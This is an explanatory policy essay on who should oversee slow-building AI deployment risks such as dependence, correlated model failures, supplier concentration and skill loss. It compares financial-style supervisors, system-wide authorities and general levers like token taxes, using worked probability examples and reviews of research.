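# Who should oversee the slow-building risks of AI deployment: dedicated supervisors or general policy levers

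## The question and the financial terms it borrows

Some risks of artificial intelligence (AI) grow slowly out of ordinary use. An organisation hands a task to an AI system, and the people who used to do the task move on. After a few years the organisation is dependent on the system, meaning that it could no longer do its work at acceptable cost if the system failed or its supplier withdrew it. This dependence deepens year by year and does little visible harm until something breaks. Where many organisations depend on the same system, they can all fail at once, which is called a correlated failure. Governments have not settled who should oversee these slow-building risks, and most of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from finance.

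In the first year of a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI model to summarise loan applications, and a hospital uses the same model to draft discharge letters. The tasks are small, someone checks the output, and the savings are real. In the second year, the bank lets the model rank applications and the hospital lets it sort referrals by urgency. By the end of the third year, forty banks and two hundred hospitals do the same with that model, because it performs best or comes with software they already own. Then the model's developer ships a faulty update. On the same morning, loans stop at all the banks and referrals pile up at all the hospitals. Every manager had a good reason for each step, but nobody was responsible for assessing the combined risk.

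Managers who intend to use AI only for small tasks may not be able to stop there. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that AI earns trust on simple work that suits it and then becomes essential, whatever senior decision-makers want. He thinks promises never to use AI for some purpose, or always to keep a human in the loop, are usually not credible while the savings are large. His claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and measurements are hard to find. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators from around the world coordinate, wrote in November 2024 that consistent data on AI use was scarce and that authorities see even less of what happens at lightly regulated firms (quoted in Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability*, 2024).

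The FSB has since drafted advice for financial institutions that adopt AI. Its June 2026 consultation sets out 12 sound practices, beginning with how a board decides whether to adopt an AI technology and at what scale, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). This advice should improve each bank's decision, but many banks may each decide carefully and still choose the same popular model.

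A dedicated supervisor could oversee the total risk, with the power to examine organisations and give them orders. Another possibility is a general lever, an instrument that changes a price, a quantity or a pace across the whole economy without singling out firms, as an interest rate or a uniform tax does.

### What each kind of authority does

A firm-level supervisor examines individual firms and can order them to change. In finance this is called a microprudential supervisor, and the Bank of England describes microprudential policy as regulation that aims to make individual financial firms more resilient. Suppose a bank has lent most of its money to property developers in one city. The supervisor's staff review the loans, judge that a local slump would cause the bank to fail, and order it to hold more capital (roughly, shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything).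 The order applies only to that bank, and a nearby bank with safer loans may not receive one.

Finance uses the term macroprudential for a system-wide authority responsible for risks that arise from many firms together. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) describes the work of Britain's macroprudential authority, the Financial Policy Committee of the Bank of England. In June 2014 the committee recommended that loans of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. One such loan can be sensible for both the borrower and the bank, but when many households are heavily indebted, they cut their spending together in a downturn and deepen it for everybody, including careful lenders.

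The committee makes recommendations to the regulators that supervise firms, who must comply or explain why they have not. It cannot aim a recommendation at a named firm. For a few tools that Parliament has approved, it can issue binding directions instead. Every quarter it sets the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must hold when credit grows fast and may use in a crisis. It can also advise the Treasury to change the perimeter, the set of firms and activities over which an authority has legal power, when risky business moves outside it.

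Monetary policy is a central bank's setting of interest rates and related instruments, mainly to control inflation. In Britain, the Monetary Policy Committee does this. Weale's *The Monetary Policy Committee* explains that the committee sets Bank Rate, the interest the Bank of England pays commercial banks on the reserves they deposit with it, and that this rate strongly influences what borrowers pay throughout the economy. If the committee raises the rate because prices are rising too fast, a family's new mortgage, a bakery's loan for an oven and a speculator's credit line all tend to become more expensive. An interest rate is the standard example of a general lever because the committee cannot use it to spare particular borrowers, such as the bakery.

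The two committees have separate jobs, though they are easy to confuse because both sit inside the Bank of England and share several senior officials. The Bank of England's *The interaction of the FPC and the MPC* describes two sets of instruments and two primary goals, the resilience of the financial system for the FPC and 2% inflation for the MPC.

The mortgage limit shows that there is a third option between supervisors and general levers, a system-wide authority. Like an interest rate, the limit applies to all the lenders it covers and requires no finding that any of them has done wrong. Like supervision, it targets one practice in one sector, and regulators of individual firms have to put it into effect. An argument against using interest rates to remedy some risk is therefore not by itself an argument for inspecting firms one at a time.

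The three would treat the 240 banks and hospitals quite differently. A firm-level supervisor would ask a single bank what it would do if the model stopped. The bank might answer that it has a contract with a staffing agency, which may be a good plan for one bank. But if forty banks called the same agency on the same morning, it would soon run out of staff, and an examiner who looks at one bank has no reason to notice that risk. A system-wide authority would start with how many institutions rely on the same model. It could cap the share of critical work that rests on one model, for example, or require a second supplier where reliance is heaviest. A uniform tax on AI computing would make all AI use more expensive and so slow adoption everywhere, including at a games studio whose use endangers no one. It would also do little to push banks towards different models, since it raises the price of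 every model alike.

Bennett and colleagues make a similar point about operational failures, which include AI outages. They treat each firm's resilience as the foundation but say it may not be enough, for reasons that include concentration, correlation and common vulnerabilities. Their examples include disruption at a critical third party, a supplier that so many regulated firms rely on that its failure could harm the system. But the Financial Policy Committee's remit is the UK financial system, so it could count the forty banks but has no responsibility for the two hundred hospitals.

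### Why finance is the usual comparison

The comparison with finance is attractive because all three kinds of authority have been tried there against debt, a risk that builds up for years. Finance has also had a version of the problem with the 240 adopters. Before the 2008 crisis, the Bank of England, the Treasury and a separate regulator of firms shared responsibility for financial stability in Britain. The UK government's *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010) concluded that "no single institution" had the responsibility, authority or powers to monitor the whole system and respond to what it found. Two senior officials had coined the word "underlap" for this, meaning that the risk fell between bodies that each had other duties. A UK government paper from 2012 gave the underlying reason, which is that firms that are individually sound can still endanger the system collectively.

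According to the Bank of England, policymakers around the world recognised that price stability and the regulation of individual firms, pursued separately, had not been enough. They responded by adding a new kind of authority. Mondaq's *Macro and microprudential supervision* lists the bodies that followed: the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States, the European Systemic Risk Board in the European Union and the Financial Policy Committee in Britain.

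The British plan of 2010 gave system-wide policy two objectives that are easy to confuse. One was to make the financial system better able to withstand shocks, and the other was to limit the build-up of risk itself, for instance by slowing a credit boom. The UK government acknowledged that success at the second would depend on the tools available, and that their effectiveness needed more work. The same distinction applies to AI. An authority could succeed in making sure that a hospital can run for a week without its model, yet fail to slow the spread of that model through all hospitals.

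### How the comparison entered AI policy

Proposals to copy financial institutions for digital technology predate the current wave of AI. In *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, Fay and Medhora (2021) asked the G20 group of large economies to create a Digital Stability Board, which Fay, who had held senior posts at the Bank of Canada, first proposed in 2019. They modelled it on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created during the financial crisis to replace what they described as a "talk shop" whose recommendations no country had to follow. The FSB had a broader mandate and a larger permanent staff than its predecessor. The Digital Stability Board would cover big data, AI and digital platforms. It would coordinate standards, monitor whether countries applied them, and assess vulnerabilities. Fay and Medhora thought it would need access to the platforms'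 data and algorithms to make these assessments, and they expected the platforms to resist.

Ian Bremmer, who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection AI, brought the term "prudential" into AI policy in August 2023. They published an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, accompanied by short papers from Eurasia Group, and called their approach technoprudentialism. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defines it as identifying and mitigating systemic risks to global stability from emerging technologies before they occur, without stifling innovation. Bremmer and Suleyman called for at least three international regimes: a scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change, an arms-control arrangement centred on the United States and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board.

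Accounts differ on what the Board would resemble. Bremmer and Suleyman's essay, *The AI power paradox* (2023), describes the overall mandate as "rather like the macroprudential role" of the FSB, the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund, and models the Board on the FSB. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) compares the Board to the FSB, central banks and other parts of the financial system working together against systemic risk. Neither mentions monetary policy, but GZERO Media's summary of the essay does. In that summary by the company, which Bremmer also founded, the Board would manage the disruptive forces of AI "as financial authorities do with monetary policy today".

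This was probably a loose paraphrase. The same summary uses "macroprudential" for the model as a whole, and Bremmer, in *The AI power paradox*, a spoken commentary on the essay, also likens technoprudentialism to macroprudential policy. Still, someone who took the summary literally would design a different institution. A board that worked like monetary policy would need one instrument to adjust, perhaps the price of computing power, and a numerical target, like the Monetary Policy Committee's 2% inflation target. It would treat the hospital and the games studio alike. The FSB assesses where the financial system is vulnerable and coordinates the authorities that can act, without any such instrument or target. Bremmer and Suleyman also insist that AI governance be "targeted, rather than one-size-fits-all" and that no single tool will do, which is hard to reconcile with an instrument like an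 interest rate.

The Board would combine system-wide oversight with a power closer to a firm-level supervisor's, the power to act against one particular model. The proposal would give it a direct line to the largest technology companies and clear authority to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had uploaded, or to direct national authorities to do so. The Financial Policy Committee has no such power over a particular bank.

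The Board's main purpose also differed from the problem of the 240 adopters. Eurasia Group justified it by the danger that rogue actors would turn AI into a weapon, and Bremmer described it as a group that could react when dangerous disruptions occur. Its brief to assess systemic vulnerabilities might cover slow-building dependence, but the essay discusses dependence mainly as a problem for countries that cannot build advanced AI and must rely on a few companies and states that can. The term "technoprudentialism" comes from a branch of policy concerned with the gradual build-up of risks, but it was applied largely to emergencies.

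The idea then reached the United Nations, where Bremmer sat on the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and, according to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, served as one of its rapporteurs. The body's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, published in December 2023, suggested a "techno-prudential model" like the macroprudential framework used "in central banking". The comparison is sound, but central banks handle both financial stability and interest rates, and a reader could think of the latter. By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that the search for a single global AI institution had faded and that many people now expected several overlapping ones. The UN body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations later that year, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a global fund, but not a stability board.

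PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that the head of the FSB has urged regulators worldwide to prioritize the safe release of advanced AI models, because increasingly autonomous systems could exploit cyber weaknesses and spread disruption through the international financial system.

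## Which AI deployment risks build up slowly

A slow-building risk of deployed AI depends on a stock, meaning an amount that accumulates and stays, such as the number of hospitals that can no longer sort referrals without one particular model. Many other risks do not build up. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, the harm comes from that one answer, so an authority that halves the number of such answers immediately halves the harm.

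Three tests identify these risks:

1. The stock test: the size of the possible harm depends on something that has accumulated over time.
2. The visibility test: no single deployer (an organisation that uses AI in its own work or product) can see the total.
3. The reversal test: undoing the build-up takes longer than the build-up did.

Careful management does not let firms get around the visibility test, as in the case of the 240 banks and hospitals. Firms also have few suppliers to choose from. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on the resilience rules for British financial firms, explains that a few companies supply the most capable models and even fewer supply the underlying infrastructure.

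For the reversal test, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) offers a formal model of a financial market in which investors choose between AI and their own judgement, under some pressure to do what their peers do. Once that pressure passes a threshold, *c\**, most investors suddenly switch to AI, and their own skill then decays through disuse. If the pressure later falls back to *c\**, they stay with AI because their own judgement has become worse. They return to it only when the pressure falls to a lower threshold, *c\*\**. Economists call this kind of gap hysteresis.

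The proof is about a model, so it cannot establish how fast real skills decay, and Meng and Chen accept that other slow-moving quantities could produce a similar trap. But it matters for general levers, because a tax that would have kept investors from switching may be too low to bring them back.

### Four conditions that can occur separately

Discussions of AI often confuse dependence, correlated failure, supplier concentration and loss of human skill, which call for different remedies. Supplier concentration means that a few companies hold most of the market. Loss of human skill means that people have become worse at a task because they stopped practising it.

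Each of these risks can occur without the others. A hospital may depend on a triage model that it built and only it uses, because referrals have tripled and even a skilled team could not read them all. Twenty lenders with twenty suppliers can all misjudge the same type of borrower because the suppliers trained their models on the same data, even though each lender could go back to paper the next day. One company might supply 90% of offices with a tool for drafting invitations that any office could replace in an afternoon. Translators may lose their fluency while their employer can choose among five interchangeable translation systems and depends on no particular one.

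These conditions tend to reinforce each other. As people lose skills, they come to depend on tools that were once only a convenience, and concentration makes it more likely that one fault reaches everyone. But an authority that measures only market shares would miss the twenty lenders.

### Two hard cases

Job displacement meets the tests only in part. AI use at work is widespread. InfoCom's *ΕΚΤ* (2026) reports a European Central Bank (ECB) survey in which 44% of employed respondents in the euro area said they used AI at work at least weekly in August 2026. In the June round, more people expected AI to raise the risk of job loss over the next year than expected it to improve their job prospects or household income. These answers measure expectations rather than actual job losses. When redundancies come, the harm is immediate and visible to the people who lose their pay, and national statistics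 record the total, so job displacement looks more like a flow of harm than a hidden stock.

One consequence of displacement does pass all three tests. If firms stop hiring trainees because AI does the junior work, the supply of experienced staff shrinks ten years later. No firm sees the total shortfall, since each assumes it can recruit from the others. Firms also can't fix the shortage quickly, because it takes years to train an experienced auditor, for example.

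The other hard case is the investment boom in AI data centres, which companies increasingly pay for with debt. According to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, the largest technology companies have issued more than $200 billion in bonds on the American market this year, and the ECB estimates their off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. Much of the debt will outlast the useful life of the chips it pays for. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports an ECB warning that a change in market mood could spread losses from shares to bonds. Direct lending by banks looks small by comparison. In June, euro area banks had commitments of €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, including €11 billion not yet drawn, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*.

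This debt accumulates, no single lender sees all of it, and repaying it takes far longer than issuing it, so the risk builds slowly. But it is hardly a risk of deployment, because investors could lose their money even if every AI system works perfectly, for instance if cheaper models undercut the leaders. Central banks already track debt and have the authority to deal with it. The boom also affects dependence indirectly, since a developer that runs out of money may have to withdraw a model that thousands of organisations need.

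### Twenty firms and one model

Suppose that each of twenty firms has a 1% chance of failing in any quarter, where failing means that it cannot do its work because its AI system has stopped. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more firms fail in the same quarter is

$$P(\text{10 or more}) = \sum_{k=10}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.01^{k}\, 0.99^{20-k} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-15}$$

That is about twice in 10^15 quarters, a period thousands of times longer than the age of the universe.

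Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from one model that all twenty share, and the other half comes from separate causes at each firm. The shared model has a 0.5% chance of failing each quarter, and every firm stops when it does. All twenty then fail together about once in 200 quarters, or once in fifty years.

| | Independent failures | Half the risk from one shared model |
|---|---|---|
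| Chance that a given firm fails in a quarter | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures per quarter | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a quarter with no failures | 82% | 90% |
| Chance that ten or more fail together | about 1.7 in 10^15 | about 1 in 200 |

A supervisor who examines one firm finds a 1% risk in both cases, and would find the same after examining that firm's record more thoroughly. The supervisor lacks a list of the other firms that use the model.

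Watching all twenty firms does not solve the problem either if the supervisor only counts past failures, because quarters without failures are more common when the firms share a model. Over ten years, there is an 82% chance that the shared model never fails. In that case, the supervisor should expect about four isolated failures, compared with eight if the firms were independent, so the more dangerous system would have the better record. To tell the two systems apart, the supervisor needs to know which model each firm uses.

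Sharing a supplier can also make each firm safer. According to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), the ECB said in November that large outside providers may improve banks' resilience because they often have early access to the AI models most capable in cyber security and know how to use them. The same ECB analysis traced about one-fifth of cyber incidents at euro area banks to third-party providers, most of which supplied general IT rather than AI. Suppose the shared model cuts each firm's total risk from 1% to 0.7%, with 0.5 percentage points of that coming from the model itself. Every firm-level supervisor would be right to approve the switch, even though all twenty firms would then fail together once in fifty years.

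Adding more firms or more AI agents does not dilute a shared fault. If each agent's loss has variance σ² and any two agents' losses have correlation ρ, the average loss across *n* agents has variance

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

As *n* grows, the second term vanishes and ρσ² remains. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop a more elaborate version for autonomous agents that share an underlying model. They calculate a single agent's expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", or how much it reaches. They then prove that adding agents to a population cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain floor. In one illustration, 256 agents need $153 each if they fail independently and $782 each if they share a model.

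Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, call the paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative, so the five-to-one ratio should not be taken as an estimate. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor and that policy must act in advance to limit shared dependence on any one model. This conclusion relies on the assumption that reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action, which fits a payment that nobody can recall better than a loan rejection that a bank can reverse the following week.

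### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The obvious remedy, having firms use different models, works only if those models fail on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using three datasets. The first contains 349 language models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

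Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong, since two models that are both right necessarily agree. On Helm, the models agreed on average 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Firms that each pick the best available model may therefore end up with similar mistakes even if they use different suppliers.

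The study also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Not all of those applicants were victims of a shared error, since unqualified applicants should be rejected everywhere.

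Later tests point the same way. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model bet on 50 questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68. The effective number of independent forecasters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which gives about 1.4 for the ten agents. At that correlation, a thousand agents would still be worth fewer than 1.5. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. For some of the questions, the models had probably seen the outcome in their training data, which complicates the result.

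Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. A surprise election result makes nearly every forecaster, human or not, wrong in the same direction, and exam writers design some wrong answers to be tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and that the finding can change drastically with the baseline and with the set of models and questions. Kim and colleagues' study used random guessing as its baseline, which is easy to exceed.

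The objection matters more for some decisions than for others. If forty banks reject the same sound borrowers, those borrowers are harmed whether the cause is common training data or difficult cases. But if forty human loan officers would have made the same error, AI has added no risk, and an order to use a second model would achieve little. A useful study would compare the models with the people they replace. The pattern may also depend on the task. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* summarises ECB simulations of financial markets in which agents based on language models were less coordinated but also less predictable.

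None of these experiments concerns outages. Two models from separate companies may share most of their mistakes and still be a good defence against one company's servers going down, provided the companies do not rent the same data centre.

### Skill loss and withdrawal

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths on the screen. It compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

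This was an observational study, so patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The centres were also busier after the AI arrived, so tired doctors or a different mix of patients could account for some of the fall. If the effect is real, it appeared within months, among experienced doctors. The study did not follow doctors after they permanently went back to working without AI, as the reversal test would require, so it doesn't show how quickly the skill returns. The loss would be a much smaller problem if doctors recovered the skill after two weeks of practice than if they needed two years.

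Withdrawals of a model can also show which customers depend on it, if anyone records the effects. In 2026, customers of the AI developer Anthropic lost access to its model Claude Fable 5 for roughly 18 days. A customer that switched to a rival model on the first afternoon was only inconvenienced, but one that stopped serving its own clients had a dependence that its managers may not have known about. This is a lenient test when rival models are still running, because an 18-day fault in something that all the suppliers share would leave customers with no alternative. Researchers have made some use of such episodes. Meng and Chen cite a study of financial work that treats Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment.

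### Measuring the stock

The most readily available figures measure the share of companies that use AI. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, states that 8% of non-financial companies in the EU said they used some form of AI in 2023, and 13% in 2024. By 2025, about 20% of EU enterprises used AI, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Adoption is growing fast, but these figures don't distinguish a shop that uses AI to write its posters from a company that could not operate without it.

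In October 2025 the FSB published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, which proposes indicators closer to the actual risk. For reliance on suppliers, they cover how critical a service is to the firm, how many firms buy it from the same company, and how easily a firm could switch to another. These correspond fairly well to dependence, concentration and difficulty of reversal. The FSB acknowledged that most authorities were at an early stage of this work and lacked common definitions. Firms also have to judge for themselves what is critical, and a firm that has gradually become dependent on a supplier may be slow to notice.

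Sorting firms by task or counting their AI suppliers can hide shared risks. According to EconoTimes, Weistroffer's November 2026 ECB paper, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, finds that a shared provider can expose institutions to the same risk even when they use its AI for different tasks. A supervisor who sorts firms by task would separate a bank that uses a model for credit scoring from one that uses it to detect fraud. The paper also traces the exposure beyond finance to banks' corporate borrowers and calls for better data on AI use. Models from different suppliers can also behave alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families may overstate diversity, and that auditors should test how the models behave and check the results against actual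 failures.

Cecchetti and colleagues start with five established sources of systemic risk in finance and ask which features of AI make them worse. The five are liquidity mismatches (promising cash on demand while holding assets that are slow to sell), common exposures, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes, and leverage. Concentration among AI providers creates single points of failure and ties institutions together. Similar models lead to similar exposures and stronger market reactions. When AI performs well in calm times, people come to trust it too much, which leads to more risk-taking and weaker oversight.

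The four economists rank the difficulty of monitoring AI first, above concentration. This ranking is their judgement rather than a measurement, and they say that the uses of AI now receiving attention may not be the ones most likely to cause systemic trouble. They also disclose that Google's NotebookLM wrote the first draft of the report's summary. If their ranking is right, an authority first needs information, before it chooses between orders to firms and a general policy lever.

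Meng and Chen go furthest and propose a single number for financial markets, an AI Monoculture Index. The theory behind their policy proposals combines four quantities in what they call the systemic risk coupling:

$$r = \frac{\phi\,\rho\,\beta}{\lambda'}$$

Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ is how similar their AI signals are, β is how strongly AI predictions feed back into the values they predict, and λ′ is how far a trade moves the price. Losses in extreme events are multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*). With φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, *r* is estimated to be between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make these losses 18% to 54% larger.

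Each of the inputs is open to question. Meng and Chen infer the 70% figure for investors using AI from the way American institutions' reported shareholdings have converged, but holdings could converge for other reasons, such as the popularity of the same few stocks. They concede that their value for β does not establish cause and effect. They also say that AI adoption erodes market depth, the market's capacity to absorb trades without large price moves. Puzzlingly, in their theory λ, which they define as the inverse of depth, falls as adoption rises, which would mean a deeper market.

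The paper's main empirical check compares how much returns vary within groups of investors in calm and stressed periods. In stressed periods, the variation hardly changed for AI-using institutions (a ratio of 1.08, statistically indistinguishable from 1) but rose by 41% for the others. This fits the paper's account, but the data are quarterly and include few crises, so the test has little statistical power. An authority could sensibly publish such an index as a research series, but tying a tax or a binding limit to it would be premature.

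### The widest versions of the claim

Some writers extend the idea from firms and markets to civilisation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, many lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption, gradually weaken institutions and reinforce one another. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

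Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over economies, governments and cultures without such a shock, and without any AI system seeking power. In their account, these institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. AI can replace these contributions one at a time, each time for good local reasons. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people lose the means to make them do so. People also can no longer use influence in one area to make up for losing it in another, because a state that does not rely on its citizens' taxes, for example, has less reason to protect their wages.

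Both accounts satisfy the visibility and reversal tests if their premises hold. The stock test is harder to satisfy because Kasirzadeh adds up harms that have no common unit, and because societies also repair damage. Courts adapt, companies patch software, and voters replace governments. Collapse requires damage to exceed repair for years, and Kasirzadeh describes how that could happen but doesn't show that it is happening.

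The main dispute over *Gradual Disempowerment* is whether people keep influence only while others need their work. Critics can point to pensioners, who produce little but vote in large numbers, and to shareholders, who control companies without working in them. People might also use their own AI systems to watch officials and bargain with employers. A defender can answer that pensioners and shareholders rely on courts, police and tax offices staffed by other people, and that governments funded by oil revenue often pay less attention to their citizens. The oil comparison has some force, though Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, is an exception.

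An authority could track a few of the quantities involved, such as the share of national income that goes to wages. But that share also changes with trade, taxation and the strength of unions, and a hospital's supervisor could not use it to judge whether the staff could still sort referrals by hand.

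## What a general lever over AI could reach

Developers set their own prices for using AI, which differ by model and customer, and no central bank sets a common one. Anyone who wants a general lever must first decide what it would act on. The proposals so far are to tax the use of models, tax or cap computing, or agree on a slower pace of development.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to prioritize a token tax. Developers bill customers by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. The government would add a percentage to the bill. At a rate of 10%, a developer that charges $1 would owe $0.10. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report the tax. Irwin and colleagues want to protect government revenue and living standards if AI displaces workers. They don't present the tax as a remedy for firms' dependence on AI.

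They also consider a tax on floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary calculations that AI chips perform. It may be easier to audit, but it would shrink as models became more efficient. If a developer halved the calculations needed for an answer, the tax on that answer would also halve, even though a hospital would rely on the answer as much as before.

Other proposals target the development of new models. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) recommends a global cap on the computing power used to train any single AI system. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to the news agency ANI.

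| Lever | What it acts on | Who would set it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | The price of using a model | National governments, alone or in groups | Deployment |
| Tax on computing | The price of calculations | National governments, alone or in groups | Both |
| Cap on training | The size of the largest training runs | Governments, by international agreement | Development |
| Agreed pace | How soon more capable models appear | Companies and governments together | Development |

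The two development levers would do little for the forty banks and two hundred hospitals, which depend on a model that already exists. Slowing frontier development might help them indirectly if rival developers used the time to catch up, because the banks would then have several good models to choose from. But it could also protect the leader if rivals needed very large training runs to compete.

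### Stein's argument and its premises

The best-known case for a general lever against slow-building risk comes from Jeremy Stein, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed). In *Overheating in Credit Markets* (2013), he asked what policymakers should do if risky lending kept growing while interest rates stayed low. He accepted that supervisors often have better-targeted tools, but pointed out that their powers don't cover all parts of the financial system equally, that firms reorganize to escape the rules, and that people tend to take risks in ways that are hard to see.

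One advantage of monetary policy over supervision, he said, is that "it gets in all of the cracks". A commercial bank, a broker, an offshore hedge fund and an off-balance-sheet vehicle all face the same market interest rates. He added that monetary policy reaches them only to the extent that rates influence the appetite for risk. How well this has worked when central banks have tried it is a separate question.

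Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. Some of the risk arises outside every authority's perimeter.
2. A general lever changes behaviour there too.
3. Whoever sets the lever needs to know little about individual firms.

Stein had some loose evidence that one kind of fragile funding can replace another. After the 2008 crisis, securities dealers' financing of corporate debt, much of it through short-term loans, stayed far below its earlier peak. Meanwhile, funds that hold risky corporate bonds took in large sums, which investors can withdraw just as quickly. In AI the perimeter problem is easier to see, because no financial authority is responsible for the hospitals.

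However, AI has few suppliers, so an authority with power over those developers could reach nearly all of their scattered customers without a tax. The premise that some users fall outside a supervisor's perimeter is most convincing for open models, which a firm can download and run on its own machines without a supplier.

Those are also the users that a token tax would miss. A firm that hosts its own model receives no bill that the government could tax. Irwin and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest monitoring chips, including through an international register of advanced ones. They would also exempt developers with revenue below a threshold and, to avoid discouraging investment, business-to-business use. The bank that buys a model to rank loan applications would therefore probably pay nothing. An interest rate has no such exemptions. The token tax works better across borders,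 because it depends on where the customer is rather than where the data centre is, though a small country might not be able to keep it. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and Irwin and colleagues expect that only a coalition could resist similar pressure.

Even a tax without exemptions would have the least effect on the organisations that matter most, those that already depend on AI. If a hospital pays £50,000 a year for a model that does £1 million worth of work, a 10% tax adds £5,000, and the hospital will pay it. An office that uses AI to design party invitations may well stop. Falling prices would also offset the tax. If the price of a given level of performance halved every year, it would take about 50 days to cancel out a 10% tax. Meng and Chen's model implies that the tax has a better chance of working early on, before skills fade.

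The third premise is partly right. To collect a token tax, the government would need information about a few suppliers rather than thousands of users. But that information is hard to get, because developers can under-report tokens, quietly substitute a cheaper model, or generate hidden reasoning that an auditor never sees. Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of audit: tests from outside the model, a standard charge for each type of model when the tests fail, and inspection of the model's internal workings. They concede that nobody has yet solved the first two.

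Setting the tax rate would be even harder. Without a measure of how much a country depends on AI, a tax authority could not tell whether 10% was too high or too low. With a general lever, the government avoids thousands of inspections but still has to estimate the country's total dependence.

### One lever and two targets

Under the Tinbergen rule, named after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has independent targets. For example, a bather needs separate hot and cold taps to set both the flow and the temperature of a shower, because a single tap controls only the flow.

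AI policy might target both the total amount of use and the share that depends on a single model. In a hypothetical case, firms use AI for 1,000 essential tasks, 800 of them on one leading model that has a 0.5% chance of failing in any quarter. The government could impose a uniform usage tax that cuts all AI use by 10%, or it could require everyone who uses the leading model to keep a tested substitute from another supplier. When the leading model fails, the substitute also fails 30% of the time, perhaps because both companies rent the same data centre.

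| | No policy | Usage tax | Rule on substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Tasks on the leading model | 800 | 720 | 800 |
| Share on the leading model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance per quarter that they all stop | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
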